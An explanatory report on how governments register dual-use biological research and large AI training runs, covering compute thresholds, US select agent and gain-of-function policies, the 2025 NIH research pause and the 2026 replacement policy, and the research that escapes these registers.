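# Registers of dual-use research and large-scale computing, and what they fail to see

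## What do these registers record, and what is a visibility gap?

Governments and research funders keep lists of work that could do great harm. The older lists cover laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous. The newer ones cover computing, especially projects that produce the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A *register* is a list that an authority keeps of the projects, sites, holders or models that fall under a rule. Most entries are there because someone has a *reporting duty*, a legal or contractual obligation to tell the authority about a project, site, model or incident. The condition that makes the duty apply is its *trigger*, such as a listed pathogen, a government grant or an amount of computation. An authority usually wants to know about more work than its register shows, and the difference is the *visibility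 gap*.

In biology, the main concern is *dual-use research of concern* (DURC), life sciences research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious, widespread harm. The usual example dates from 2011, when two projects on the bird flu virus H5N1 set off a long public argument. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). The researchers wanted to know how the virus might come to spread among mammals. That knowledge could help officials watch for the next pandemic, but it could also help someone trying to start one. Nothing about the work was illicit. DURC has a legitimate purpose by definition, which is why authorities try to list and review it rather than ban it.

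The counterpart in AI is the large *training run*, the computation that uses data to set a model's parameters. These are the numbers that make up the model, often many billions of them. Regulators would rather sort models by what they can do, but as Belfield (2025) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, people often learn what a system can do only after its training or even its release. Regulators therefore use the size of the training run as a stand-in for the danger of the resulting model.

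### Why an authority wants a list first

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for more visibility. First, if a company ignores a law requiring safety measures during training, a court can penalise it only if somebody finds out. Second, officials who want to forecast where AI is heading need data on who is building what, much as climate forecasters need data on emissions. Third, states that sign a treaty need some way to show each other that they are keeping it.

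Registers also serve a legal purpose. A company that registers with the state has to name an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf, and without one, a lawsuit can't begin. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue that registration is often the first step towards any legal action. The paper found similar registers supporting the regulation of drugs, food plants, chemicals and nuclear material, but almost nothing comparable for advanced AI. Until recently, Belfield writes, governments learned of a new leading model when its developer announced it publicly, or earlier if the developer chose to tell them.

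A register gives an authority an address to inspect and a party to hold responsible, but it does not by itself stop anything. McKernon and colleagues intentionally limit their proposed AI registry in this way, with no licensing requirement or mandatory safety standards, and it mostly collects facts the developer already has.

### Six ways for an authority to learn about the work

People use "registration" loosely for several different arrangements. They differ in who has to act, at what moment, and with what result.

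| Arrangement | Who acts | When | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The authority or funder searches its own files or public information | When it chooses | A snapshot; outsiders file nothing |
| Registration | The holder or developer files an entry | Before holding, using or releasing the thing, with later updates | A standing entry with a responsible party, often open to inspection |
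| Advance notification | The researcher or developer sends notice | Before the work starts or reaches the trigger | The authority can ask questions; the work may go on meanwhile |
| Periodic reporting | A party already under the rule sends a report | At fixed intervals | The authority can compare each report with the last |
| Incident reporting | Whoever had the accident or found the misuse reports it | After the event | Investigation, warnings to others, sometimes penalties |
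| Licensing | The applicant asks and the authority decides | Before the work starts or the product goes out | No lawful work without permission, which the authority can withdraw |

An inventory takes the least effort for everyone involved, but it can contain only what the authority can look up. A funder can search its own grants but has no record of experiments funded by others. Sastry and colleagues describe a rough equivalent for AI, though they judge it too coarse to rely on alone. In it, officials use public information about chips and data centres to work out which companies have the most computing power.

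Labels such as "registry" can mislead, and the important difference is whether someone may start work as soon as they have filed an entry. A *select agent* is a pathogen or toxin on a US statutory list, and nobody in the United States may possess one without a certificate of registration, whoever funds the work. The Congressional Research Service, citing the select agent programme's report for 2022, gives 234 registered organisations and 8,516 registered individuals. McKernon and colleagues count the programme among their examples of registries. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on how governments might supervise the most capable models, treats it as a precedent for requiring approval while a technology is still in development. Both descriptions fit, because the holder files an entry but may not lawfully begin until the authority issues a certificate, and registration also involves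 background checks and inspections.

Advance notification can become licensing over time. Belfield describes how this could happen for AI. Companies would first tell the government about a planned training run, later submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually wait for approval. The European Union has so far taken only the notification step. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gave two weeks' grace when the duty took effect on 2 August 2025 to developers whose large models were finished, in training or planned for the EU market. US rules for biology go further. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, describes a July 2026 policy that requires every party to review a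 project and attest that it is not of a prohibited kind before funding or work proceeds. An *attestation* is a signed statement by a researcher or institution that a project does or does not fall under a rule.

What a register misses depends a good deal on when developers must file. McKernon and colleagues would have developers register a model before its public release. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives reasons to think that this is late: a thief can steal a model before release, and a company can use it internally without ever releasing it. Developers now increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). A register that depends on release would hold nothing about such a model. Periodic reports can cover part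 of the time before release. Charnock and colleagues wrote their list of what to disclose (capabilities, usage, safety measures and internal governance) partly for the private periodic reports that new rules in California, New York and the EU require.

Incident reports have the advantage of describing real events. The designers of a reporting system have to decide how bad an event must be before it counts, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises starting with a narrow definition so that useful information isn't lost among too many reports. Even a well-designed system contains nothing about risky work that has so far caused no incident.

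### How big is a training run?

A trigger for AI must be based on a number that a developer can calculate early. The usual choice is *training compute*, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic step. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a machine's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the distinction with Nvidia's A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, one A100 completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Rules about training runs use total FLOP, while rules about *clusters*, sets of AI chips joined by a fast network to work on one task, tend to use FLOP/s.

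For many language models the total follows from two figures the developer has settled before the run starts:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more. The European Commission offers the formula for some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

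Take a model with 250 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than twice the EU's legal *compute threshold* of 10^25 FLOP, but less than a quarter of the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force. The same run would therefore trigger a duty under the EU rule but not under the US one. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and its predecessor GPT-2 at a ten-thousandth of that. A single A100 would take more than two thousand years to complete the example run.

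The European Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 per cent. In the example, that margin gives a range of about 1.6 to 2.9 × 10^25, which is still between the two thresholds. But if a developer estimates a run at 9 × 10^24, a true figure 30 per cent higher would be over the EU threshold.

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds like these as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but consider them too crude for deciding what safety measures each model needs. Officials will spend their time on harmless models if the threshold is low and miss some dangerous ones if it is high, and nobody is sure where the right level lies.

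### The steps between a project and its entry

A project has to get through five steps before it appears correctly on a register:

1. It falls within the legal scope of the rule. Much privately funded biology in the United States drops out here, since federal policy and guidance generally do not cover it.
2. It is above the trigger: the pathogen is on the list, or the training compute is over the threshold.
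3. Somebody responsible for the project recognises that the rule applies.
4. That person, or the institution, reports it.
5. The report is accurate, and stays accurate as the project changes.

The recognition step gets less attention than it should. It is easy to check whether a freezer contains a listed pathogen, but whether an experiment might yield dangerous knowledge is a matter of opinion, and the person judging is usually the one who wants to do the experiment. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the latest US policy as a move away from a limited list of regulated pathogens and towards the potential consequences of the research. A trigger based on consequences can cover dangerous work on an organism that nobody thought to list, but it also leaves more projects whose own staff fail to recognise that they qualify.

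An invented example shows how the losses add up. An authority would want to know about 100 projects. Of these, 75 are in scope, meaning here that they fall under the law and are above its trigger. The people in charge recognise 80 per cent of the 75, or 60, and report 90 per cent of those, or 54. All 54 reports are accurate, which is a generous assumption.

Institutions can truthfully tell an official that they have reported 90 per cent of the projects they recognise as covered by the rule, even though the register holds just over half of the projects that matter. Of the 46 missing projects, 25 were never covered by the rule, 15 were covered but nobody noticed, and only 6 went unreported by people who knew they had a duty to report.

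Heavier penalties for failing to report could add at most the 6 projects that were recognised but not reported. If everyone recognised their projects and reporting stayed at 90 per cent, the register would hold 67 or 68. Extending the rule to all 100 projects, with recognition and reporting unchanged, would give 72. That last figure is probably optimistic, because the added projects might include some from small companies with no compliance office and a lower rate of recognition. In practice, the official knows about the 54 reported projects and might learn of the 60 recognised ones through an audit, but nobody provides the total of 100.

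### Small laboratories and very large computers

Pathogen work can be small and cheap. A few trained people in an ordinary-looking building may be enough, and from the street a project that should be on a register looks the same as one that need not be. Even specialised laboratories are hard to count. The Congressional Research Service lists 187 organisations with laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest grade of containment, and 8 with laboratories at level 4, the highest, all registered because they work with select agents. Laboratories that hold no select agents need not register under that programme, so the national total may be higher. This difficulty mainly worsens the problem of failure to report, because an authority has little independent evidence to check its entries against. Low cost also makes it harder to settle which work a register covers, because a rule may apply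 only through a funder's conditions, and work that needs no large grant can do without that funder.

The most advanced AI training, by contrast, needs scarce chips and a lot of electricity. In its sample calculations, the European Commission rates Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second and assumes developers achieve half of that in practice. At that rate, the 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP run above would occupy 10,000 chips for about 53 days, which few organisations can manage. Belfield thinks governments could concentrate on five to ten companies. He observes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas each item on the international control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. An authority that suspects an unreported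 run can therefore look for the chips, the building and the power supply.

The size of a data centre helps much less with the other steps. Sastry and colleagues concede that knowing where a data centre is and who owns it reveals little about what its computers are doing, since most AI developers rent their chips remotely and most large data centres also do other work. So the authority may find the building and still be unable to tell whether a training run took place there, or whether the developer's figure for it is right. Any computation threshold will also miss some work that matters, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, and a narrow model that took little computation to train can still be dangerous. In biology, a register based on a list of pathogens similarly misses work on dangerous pathogens that aren't listed.

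Belfield acknowledges that chips and power use would reveal less if larger runs stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved sharply, or if developers learned to spread a training run across many distant sites. This visibility is also limited to training. Running a single copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and anyone who obtains the file can pass it on, so a register of training runs does little to show where the models are afterwards.

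## How does the United States inventory risky biological research, and what have its counts found?

The United States tracks risky biology in two separate ways. It keeps a statutory register of everyone who holds certain pathogens and toxins. Funders and universities also look for worrying experiments among federally funded projects, under a series of policies attached to that funding. The two systems count different things, and people easily mistake either count for a total of dangerous research.

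### A register of holders and a set of grant conditions

The Federal Select Agent Program, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) runs jointly with the Department of Agriculture, keeps the statutory register. Anyone who holds a select agent must register, regardless of who funds the work.

The programme mainly covers possession, but it also reviews some experiments. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, describes "restricted experiments" that need the programme's approval in advance. These include making a select agent resistant to a drug in a way that could make the disease harder to control, and building a hybrid of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. The programme publishes how many of these experiments it reviews, approves and denies each year.

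HHS added certain SARS hybrids to the list in November 2021, in the second year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Until officials list an organism, a laboratory can hold it without reporting it to the programme.

The funding policies apply to research supported by federal grants. A company that keeps Ebola virus at its own expense must register it with the Select Agent Program but has no federal funder to report to. A university team that uses a federal grant to alter an unlisted virus does not deal with the program, but its funder may ask what the team expects the altered virus to do. Work on Ebola under a federal grant is subject to both sets of rules.

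### What each funding policy added

The 2012 policy ordered agencies to review the research they already funded or carried out. Reviewers had to count how many projects used any of 15 named agents and toxins, how many they could reasonably expect to produce any of seven listed effects, such as making the agent spread more easily, and how many met the full definition of DURC. A project to improve a diagnostic test for Ebola, for example, would enter the first count and probably neither of the others. HHS agencies had to send these totals twice a year to the president's homeland security adviser, with a summary of the risks and of what the researchers were doing about them.

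In September 2014 a second policy moved part of the job to universities and other research institutions. Any institution that received federal life sciences money and worked with the 15 agents had to set up an *institutional review entity*, a committee that decides whether a project is DURC. For DURC projects, the researcher needed a plan for reducing the risks, and the committee had to review the plan regularly. Many institutions already had a biosafety committee for work with engineered DNA, and they could give it the new task. Reviewers close to the laboratory can notice when a project changes, but they are also judging their colleagues' work.

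Within weeks, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) that it would withhold new money from certain *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait. A series of safety incidents at government laboratories had prompted the decision. The pause covered experiments that officials expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible, and it gave the government time to work out which experiments needed extra oversight.

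As a result, the White House science office recommended in 2017 that all departments review such research before funding it, and HHS adopted a framework for its own reviews that year. The framework covered *enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. A potential pandemic pathogen is one that would probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death, and an enhanced one results from increasing its transmissibility or virulence. This definition did not list any agents, so the move away from lists began well before 2026. A separate HHS group judged each referred project against eight criteria, including whether the possible benefits to society justified the risks and whether the researchers could cope with an accident.

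In May 2024 the White House science office tried to combine the dual-use and pandemic rules in one system, and gave departments until May 2025 to prepare. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required a replacement for that system. Two days later NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) withdrew the agency's instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy.

### What the counts measure

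Most of what the public knows about the size of this research comes from GAO's report of January 2026.

| What officials count | Result | Who receives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| NIH proposals and projects using agents covered by the dual-use policies | About 200 to 300 a year, December 2017 to June 2024 | Given to GAO by NIH officials |
| HHS projects expected to produce one of the seven effects | HHS does not publish it | The White House |
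| HHS projects that meet the definition of DURC | HHS does not publish it | The White House |
| Projects that NIH sent to department-level review as possible enhanced potential pandemic pathogen work | 4, from 2018 to July 2025 | The public, through ASPR's website |

The figure of 200 to 300 projects a year covers all NIH-supported research on a short list of dangerous organisms, including work on tests, treatments and basic biology that nobody considers a threat. It does not show how many of those projects were dual-use research of concern. HHS reports that number only within the government, a practice GAO has asked it to change. The annual figures also can't be added together, because many projects run for several years, as NIH officials warned GAO. A sum over the whole period would give roughly 1,300 to 1,950 projects, but it would count a five-year grant five times.

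Two other HHS agencies, ASPR and the Food and Drug Administration, said that as of December 2024 they had funded neither DURC nor research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. ASPR's panels reject proposals that involve gain-of-function work.

Of the four projects sent to department-level review, three became acceptable for HHS funding after changes or cuts, and HHS did not fund the fourth. For two of the four, the review group recommended changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks, but it found no feasible, safer way to answer the same scientific question.

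The count of four in about seven years may understate how common this research is, because other people filter proposals before they reach the department. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH where much of this sorting happens, a committee decides whether a proposal needs the department's review. If it does, the researcher can go ahead with the review, alter or remove the work that caused the concern, or submit a different proposal, and only the first choice adds to the count.

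A total of four could therefore mean that hardly anyone proposes such experiments, or that many people propose them and then redesign the work when they learn what the review involves. Redesign may be the best available outcome for safety, since it removes the dangerous part, but the count does not include it. The total would also be low if the committee often failed to recognise qualifying proposals. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS settle on standard terms for identifying these proposals, and HHS had not done so by December 2025.

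Dividing four by NIH's 200 to 300 projects on listed agents would not give a meaningful share of dangerous projects. The 2017 rule has no list of agents, so a project can qualify for department-level review without being among those 200 to 300.

### The 2025 search at NIH

Executive Order 14292 required agencies to stop funding *dangerous gain-of-function* (DGOF) research until a new policy existed. In an order of 7 May, NIH barred new applications for such research, but it still had to identify the work already under way.

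A second notice, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) of 18 June, set out how NIH would terminate or suspend such research. NIH would end its support for DGOF projects in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight. It would suspend the rest and accept no requests for exceptions. All NIH award holders also had twelve days, until 30 June, to review their research and report any DGOF project that NIH had not already identified, including unfunded collaborations.

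The definition they had to apply came from the executive order. DGOF research was work on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease by making the agent more harmful or more transmissible. It had to be capable of "significant societal consequences", and it had to seek or achieve at least one of these outcomes:

1. The agent's harmful effects increase.
2. Immunity or vaccination protects less well against it.
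3. It resists useful drugs or other interventions, or becomes harder to detect.
4. It becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread.
5. It can infect different hosts or tissues.
6. A human population becomes more susceptible to it.
7. An eradicated or extinct agent exists again.

NIH was also searching its own files, which led to a dispute. The director's office asked NIAID for projects that could fall under the definition of DGOF research. Staff drew up a list, then removed the projects they decided did not meet the definition. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, then ordered them to submit the full list so that NIH could pause everything on it.

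NIH defended this in a statement on X, preserved in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. It said that staff had "inappropriately" made their own assessment of which projects counted, that Memoli had corrected them so that NIH would comply with the executive order, and that the pause was temporary. On this view, NIAID's task was to find candidates, their danger would be judged later under rules that didn't yet exist, and until then it was safer to stop too many projects than too few.

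The results upset many people who work on infectious disease. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research and treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, reported that more than 40 awards had been suspended. It counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them, more than earlier press reports had found. It also reported that Memoli had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension in a letter to the White House, which the journal *Science* obtained. Nobody outside NIH could tell how many of those were about tuberculosis. Citing the *Washington Post*, the group said Memoli had put nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies on the list after NIH's own reviewers judged them safe.

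Treatment Action Group is an interested party and its account of the *Post*'s reporting is second-hand, but its objections are specific. NIH had flagged 12 of the 22 tuberculosis awards under the outcome on drug resistance and detection. The group argued that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the tuberculosis bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or escape the immune system. It said that such resistance already exists in patients and that some of the studies aimed to weaken the organism. It also said the awards had passed peer review and met the existing rules on biological hazards.

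The American Society for Microbiology argued in a letter it led that the paused work already received close scrutiny, and that NIH risked driving scientists out of the field by ignoring this oversight.

The objection about earlier reviews is weaker than it looks, because those reviews tested the projects against the rules in force at the time. A project can be safe to carry out in a well-run laboratory and still fall under a new definition based on the consequences of its results. The objection about tuberculosis is much stronger. A laboratory that makes a bacterium resistant to a drug to find out which gene is responsible has arguably produced the outcome on the list. Whether the work is *dangerous* gain-of-function research then depends almost entirely on whether it could have significant societal consequences, and NIH's notice included no test for that. NIAID's staff evidently thought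 that some projects could not have such consequences.

NIH's instructions were also inconsistent. The June notice ordered the suspension of projects "meeting the definition", which is hard to do unless someone decides which projects meet it. The director's office asked for projects that *could potentially* meet it. Staff who shortened the list were doing what the notice seemed to require, and Memoli restored it to match the wider request. A wide search makes sense as a first pass because a reviewer can clear harmless projects later, but suspending every project it finds makes much less sense when nobody is available to clear them.

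The temporary pause was still in place more than a year after the search. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July 2026, announced that all projects identified as potential DGOF research under the agency's 2025 notices remained paused.

These totals can't be compared with the earlier ones either. GAO's yearly range of 200 to 300 counts work on listed agents, while the 2025 figure counts work that officials thought might have a listed outcome, whatever the organism. The 2025 figure is at least 213, made up of more than 40 suspended awards and 172 further candidates, and it falls within GAO's range only by coincidence.

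### From named agents to expected consequences

The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026 and became public eight days later. It bans federal funding for DGOF research and allows funding for *potential* DGOF research only after a special review. It drops the dual-use policies' list of agents, and the text ASPR published defines a biological agent as any microorganism, infectious material or toxin, natural or engineered, that can harm people, animals, plants, supplies or the environment. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a law firm's summary for research institutions, points out that they must now check all their life sciences research, including work that nobody has considered risky before.

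The seven outcomes carry over from the executive order, with some extensions. The one on susceptibility now includes animals and plants as well as people. A footnote adds mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. The most important change is that research now counts as DGOF if it is intended to produce one of the outcomes, produces one, or has a "substantial risk" of producing one. The executive order covered only the first two cases. An experiment can therefore fall under the ban because it was likely to produce a more transmissible virus, even if the researcher never wanted one.

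Supporters like the policy mainly for its broad wording. Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomed that wording in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, a commentary for the campaign group Biosafety Now, arguing that no number of lists can cover everything biologists might do, which is hard to dispute.

However, a rule about consequences requires people to predict them. The policy's definition of "significant negative societal consequences" includes examples such as a surge in hospital admissions that strains the health system, or trade losses in an important farm product. Research "has the potential" to produce an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", not if it is technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy doesn't quantify "non-trivial" or define "substantial risk", although the government bans a project or sends it for review depending on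 whether it poses a substantial risk of such consequences or merely has the potential to produce them.

### One proposal under the 2026 policy

In a hypothetical example of the procedure, a university team wants a federal grant to study how a bacterium that infects hospital patients becomes resistant to an antibiotic.

Before submitting anything, the *principal investigator*, the scientist who leads the project, must attest in writing whether the work is DGOF or potential DGOF research. The experiments will produce resistant bacteria, so one of the seven outcomes clearly applies. The consequences are harder to judge. If the team expects strains no worse than those already found in hospitals, the investigator may reasonably attest that the research is neither. If the new strains might resist the last drug that works, the research probably falls into one of the two categories, and the investigator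 must prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits with the university's institutional review entity. That committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise, none of whom may have a conflict of interest.

A designated university official then certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate and truthful. The university also attests that someone evaluated the proposal and that the investigator's attestation is correct. A university that signs without checking shares the risk if the attestation is wrong.

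The funding agency checks the attestations for every proposal it is considering funding, and must look for potential DGOF research that the investigator and university failed to identify. If the agency disagrees with the team and treats the antibiotic study as potential DGOF research, it notifies the university and asks for a full assessment of risks and benefits and a *risk mitigation plan*. The plan must describe changes to the experiments that will keep them from becoming DGOF research, and safeguards such as cybersecurity and limits on who may enter the laboratory.

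These papers go to a single independent third-party review panel for the whole government. Its members are to come from fields that include microbiology, medicine, ethics, law enforcement and national security. The panel has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation, or 30 days in an expedited review for a declared emergency or a matter critical to national security. The funding agency makes the final decision.

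Weighing benefits against risks will be hard even for an expert panel. GAO reviewed the literature and found broad agreement that gain-of-function research of concern can pose safety and security risks, but no agreement on how much it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. The eight experts GAO interviewed were evenly split on whether it had helped.

If the team gets its grant, the university's committee reviews the work at least once a year. The investigator should halt the research if the risk of DGOF increases. If the work may have become DGOF research, the investigator must stop at once and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. If the investigator fails to recognise and report unexpected DGOF research, both the investigator and the university may lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Mondaq's summary also warns of liability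 under the False Claims Act, a law against obtaining government money by false statements.

The review body publishes its recommendations each year, leaving out sensitive details. Funding agencies also report annually to the White House on the projects the body reviewed, and pass on what institutions have told them about similar work paid for with non-federal money. The policy has separate provisions for research abroad and for purely computational work.

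The most useful addition for counting risky research may be the negative attestation, a signed "no" from investigators who say their proposals don't involve it. HHS's older totals included only the projects that reviewers had picked out. Now each federal life sciences proposal should carry a signed answer, agencies must keep their attestation records for audit, and the review body can check a sample of the "no" answers. Officials could in principle calculate the share of proposals each institution flags and ask why two similar universities differ. But a signed "no" shows only what the investigator believed or was willing to sign.

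### What was in place by December 2026

The policy set three main deadlines. Federal agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to create the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to research institutions. The institutions had 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to set up their committees, designate the responsible official and introduce annual training, so their deadline had not yet passed in December 2026.

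It is uncertain whether the agencies met the two earlier deadlines. In its July notice, NIH tied the end of the pause to both, since flagged projects can move forward only once the guidance and the review body exist. The law firm Jones Day (2026) described the policy in a newsletter dated 17 November, the day the guidance was due, but mentioned neither the guidance nor the review body. That is weak evidence of a delay, because the item was a short summary and could easily have left out a recent announcement.

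The policy is also inconsistent about how long agencies have to issue their implementation guidance. Its opening pages give them 180 days, but a later passage gives them 120, which is the figure NIH's notice uses. An agency that read only the opening pages could believe it had until the middle of January.

### Why a vague definition causes errors in both directions

The policy's wording is loose in other places besides the conflicting dates. One passage requires a review committee at institutions whose federally funded work has the potential for DGOF, while another requires one at every institution with any federal life sciences funding. Researchers should halt work that "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research", which puts one possibility inside another. The provisions on risk mitigation plans are harder to reconcile. The policy defines a risk mitigation plan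 as not being a plan for allowing potential DGOF research to take place, yet an investigator whose potential DGOF project wins funding must carry out the research under one.

*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest entry from the Society of Environmental Journalists, summarised a news report in which even some supporters of tighter regulation feared that the new rules' vague wording would add to the confusion.

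The tuberculosis grants suggest how vague rules put harmless work on a list. Missed projects are harder to find, but an episode from the earlier funding pause shows how one might be missed. In 2016 the research group EcoHealth Alliance was entering the third year of a $3.1 million NIH grant that included work with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to The Intercept (2021), the group's progress report described two planned experiments that would use hybrid viruses to infect mice with human-like traits. Two NIH staff members wrote back that the experiments "appear to involve research covered under the pause".

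The pause applied to work that one could "reasonably" expect to make SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals. Looking up the virus on a list could not settle whether a project met that test. The question came up because two officials read a progress report and had doubts. It might never have come up if they had read less carefully or the report had been vaguer.

The 2026 policy gives investigators reason to read the definition narrowly, because answering "yes" means extra paperwork, a review of perhaps three months and the possibility of losing the grant. Compliance offices have reason to read it broadly, because a university that lets a wrong "no" through could lose federal funding for years. The prevailing reading will vary by institution.

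A hypothetical example shows the effect on a register. A group of cautious institutions and a group of lenient ones each run 500 projects, 5 of them dangerous. The cautious group flags all 5 dangerous projects and a fifth of its 495 harmless ones, or 99. The lenient group flags 2 of its dangerous projects and about 1 in 100 of its harmless ones, or 5. The resulting register has 111 entries, of which 104 are harmless, and it omits 3 of the 10 dangerous projects.

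Ordering everyone to be cautious would put all 10 dangerous projects on the register, along with 198 harmless ones. If everyone were lenient, the register would shrink to about 14 entries and miss 6 of the dangerous projects. Changing how strict people are reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, agencies would have to help reviewers distinguish dangerous projects from harmless ones, for instance with worked examples of antibiotic studies that do and don't qualify. The policy leaves this to the implementation guidance, which is supposed to define the review standards.

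## Which biological research stays off the lists?

Clearer guidance would help reviewers at federally funded universities, but much research never reaches them. Most US rules on risky experiments are conditions of federal funding, and the Select Agent Program covers only listed organisms, so a company that alters an unlisted virus with its own money may have no federal authority to report to. The US also has little authority over foreign laboratories, and when a design exists only on a computer, there is no pathogen to register.

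### How much pathogen research is private?

By the usual estimates, private organisations carry out about a quarter of human pathogen research activity in the United States, and about a quarter of those organisations are "invisible", meaning that their laboratories are privately run, receive no government funding and do not work with select agents. Both estimates come from Gryphon Scientific's *Characterizing Private-Sector Research on Human Pathogens in the United States* (2023), a consultancy report funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Greene and two co-authors had already given them in *The Danger of 'Invisible' Biolabs Across the U.S.* (2023), an opinion piece that described the report as forthcoming. Greene, Cerles and Casagrande (2024) presented the research they had done at the firm in *Characterizing the Private Sector in US Human Pathogen Research*, published in the journal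 *Health Security*.

One of the two quarters is a share of research activity and the other is a share of organisations. Multiplying them puts the invisible share of research at about 6 per cent, which is right only if invisible organisations do as much research, on average, as other private ones. If they do half as much, the share is under 4 per cent, and if they do twice as much, it is 10 per cent. Small start-ups are probably more likely than large drug companies to have neither federal money nor select agents, which suggests a share near the lower end, but this is a guess.

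On Greene's figures, about three quarters of the private organisations have either government funding or select agents, so some federal office has a reason to know about them. People who cite the estimate tend to leave this out. *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (Howell, 2026) uses the private quarter to show how much escapes rules that generally apply only to federally funded research, which overstates the gap because a private company can hold a federal grant. The federal office may still know very little about an organisation's research. A company that registers because it stores anthrax might also study an unlisted flu virus with its own money, and its registration would not cover that project.

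The estimate is also about human pathogen research in general, most of which nobody would call dangerous. Gerald Epstein, a former White House biosecurity official whose work influenced the 2017 review framework, is not sure that any private laboratory does the kind of high-risk work that framework covers, according to Undark's *Overseeing the Research That Might Start a Pandemic* (2024). If one does, it is largely unregulated. The estimate cannot show whether the number of invisible laboratories doing concerning gain-of-function work is zero or several.

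In another respect, the quarter counted as private is too small, because it leaves out universities, where a drug company may pay for a professor's experiments. Such arrangements may be becoming more common. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018), a study of one privately sponsored virus project, notes that 2013 was the first year the federal government paid for less than half of the country's basic research.

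A commentary in CalMatters (2023) cites a 2017 GAO report that put the private or commercial share of biosafety level 3 laboratories at 16 per cent. This need not contradict the estimate of a quarter, since much work on human pathogens takes place at level 2, but it does little to show how much research a broader rule would bring in. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2023) says this is difficult to know for certain. It describes a circular problem in which Congress would like to know the size of the gap before it legislates, but nobody has to supply the numbers without legislation.

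### What the 2026 policy asks about private money

The policy of July 2026 partly closes the gap. Under the text ASPR published, any institution with federal life sciences funding must have a way of identifying DGOF and potential DGOF research that others pay for. It must report this work once a year to its main federal life sciences funder, which passes the reports on to the White House. The funder treats the reports as confidential business information where appropriate.

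The 2014 policy already covered work with 15 named agents at universities that received federal money, whoever funded the particular project. The new duty has no list of agents, so it can also cover foundation-funded work on a virus that officials have never named.

| Who does the work, and who pays | What the 2026 policy requires |
|---|---|
| Federal grantee, with federal money | A signed attestation with the proposal; no funding for DGOF research |
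| Institution with federal life sciences funds, using other money | A yearly report of DGOF and potential DGOF work |
| Company or institute without federal life sciences funds | No report; the policy "strongly" encourages equivalent oversight |
| Foreign laboratory, with US federal money | Names of key staff and institutions; no funding if an entity of concern is involved |
| Purely computational project | No prohibition unless an entity of concern is involved |

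The policy requires institutions to report privately funded DGOF research but does not ban it. It only encourages them to have plans for preventing and stopping such research. This policy would allow a university to use a donor's money for an experiment that the government refuses to fund, as long as it reported the experiment.

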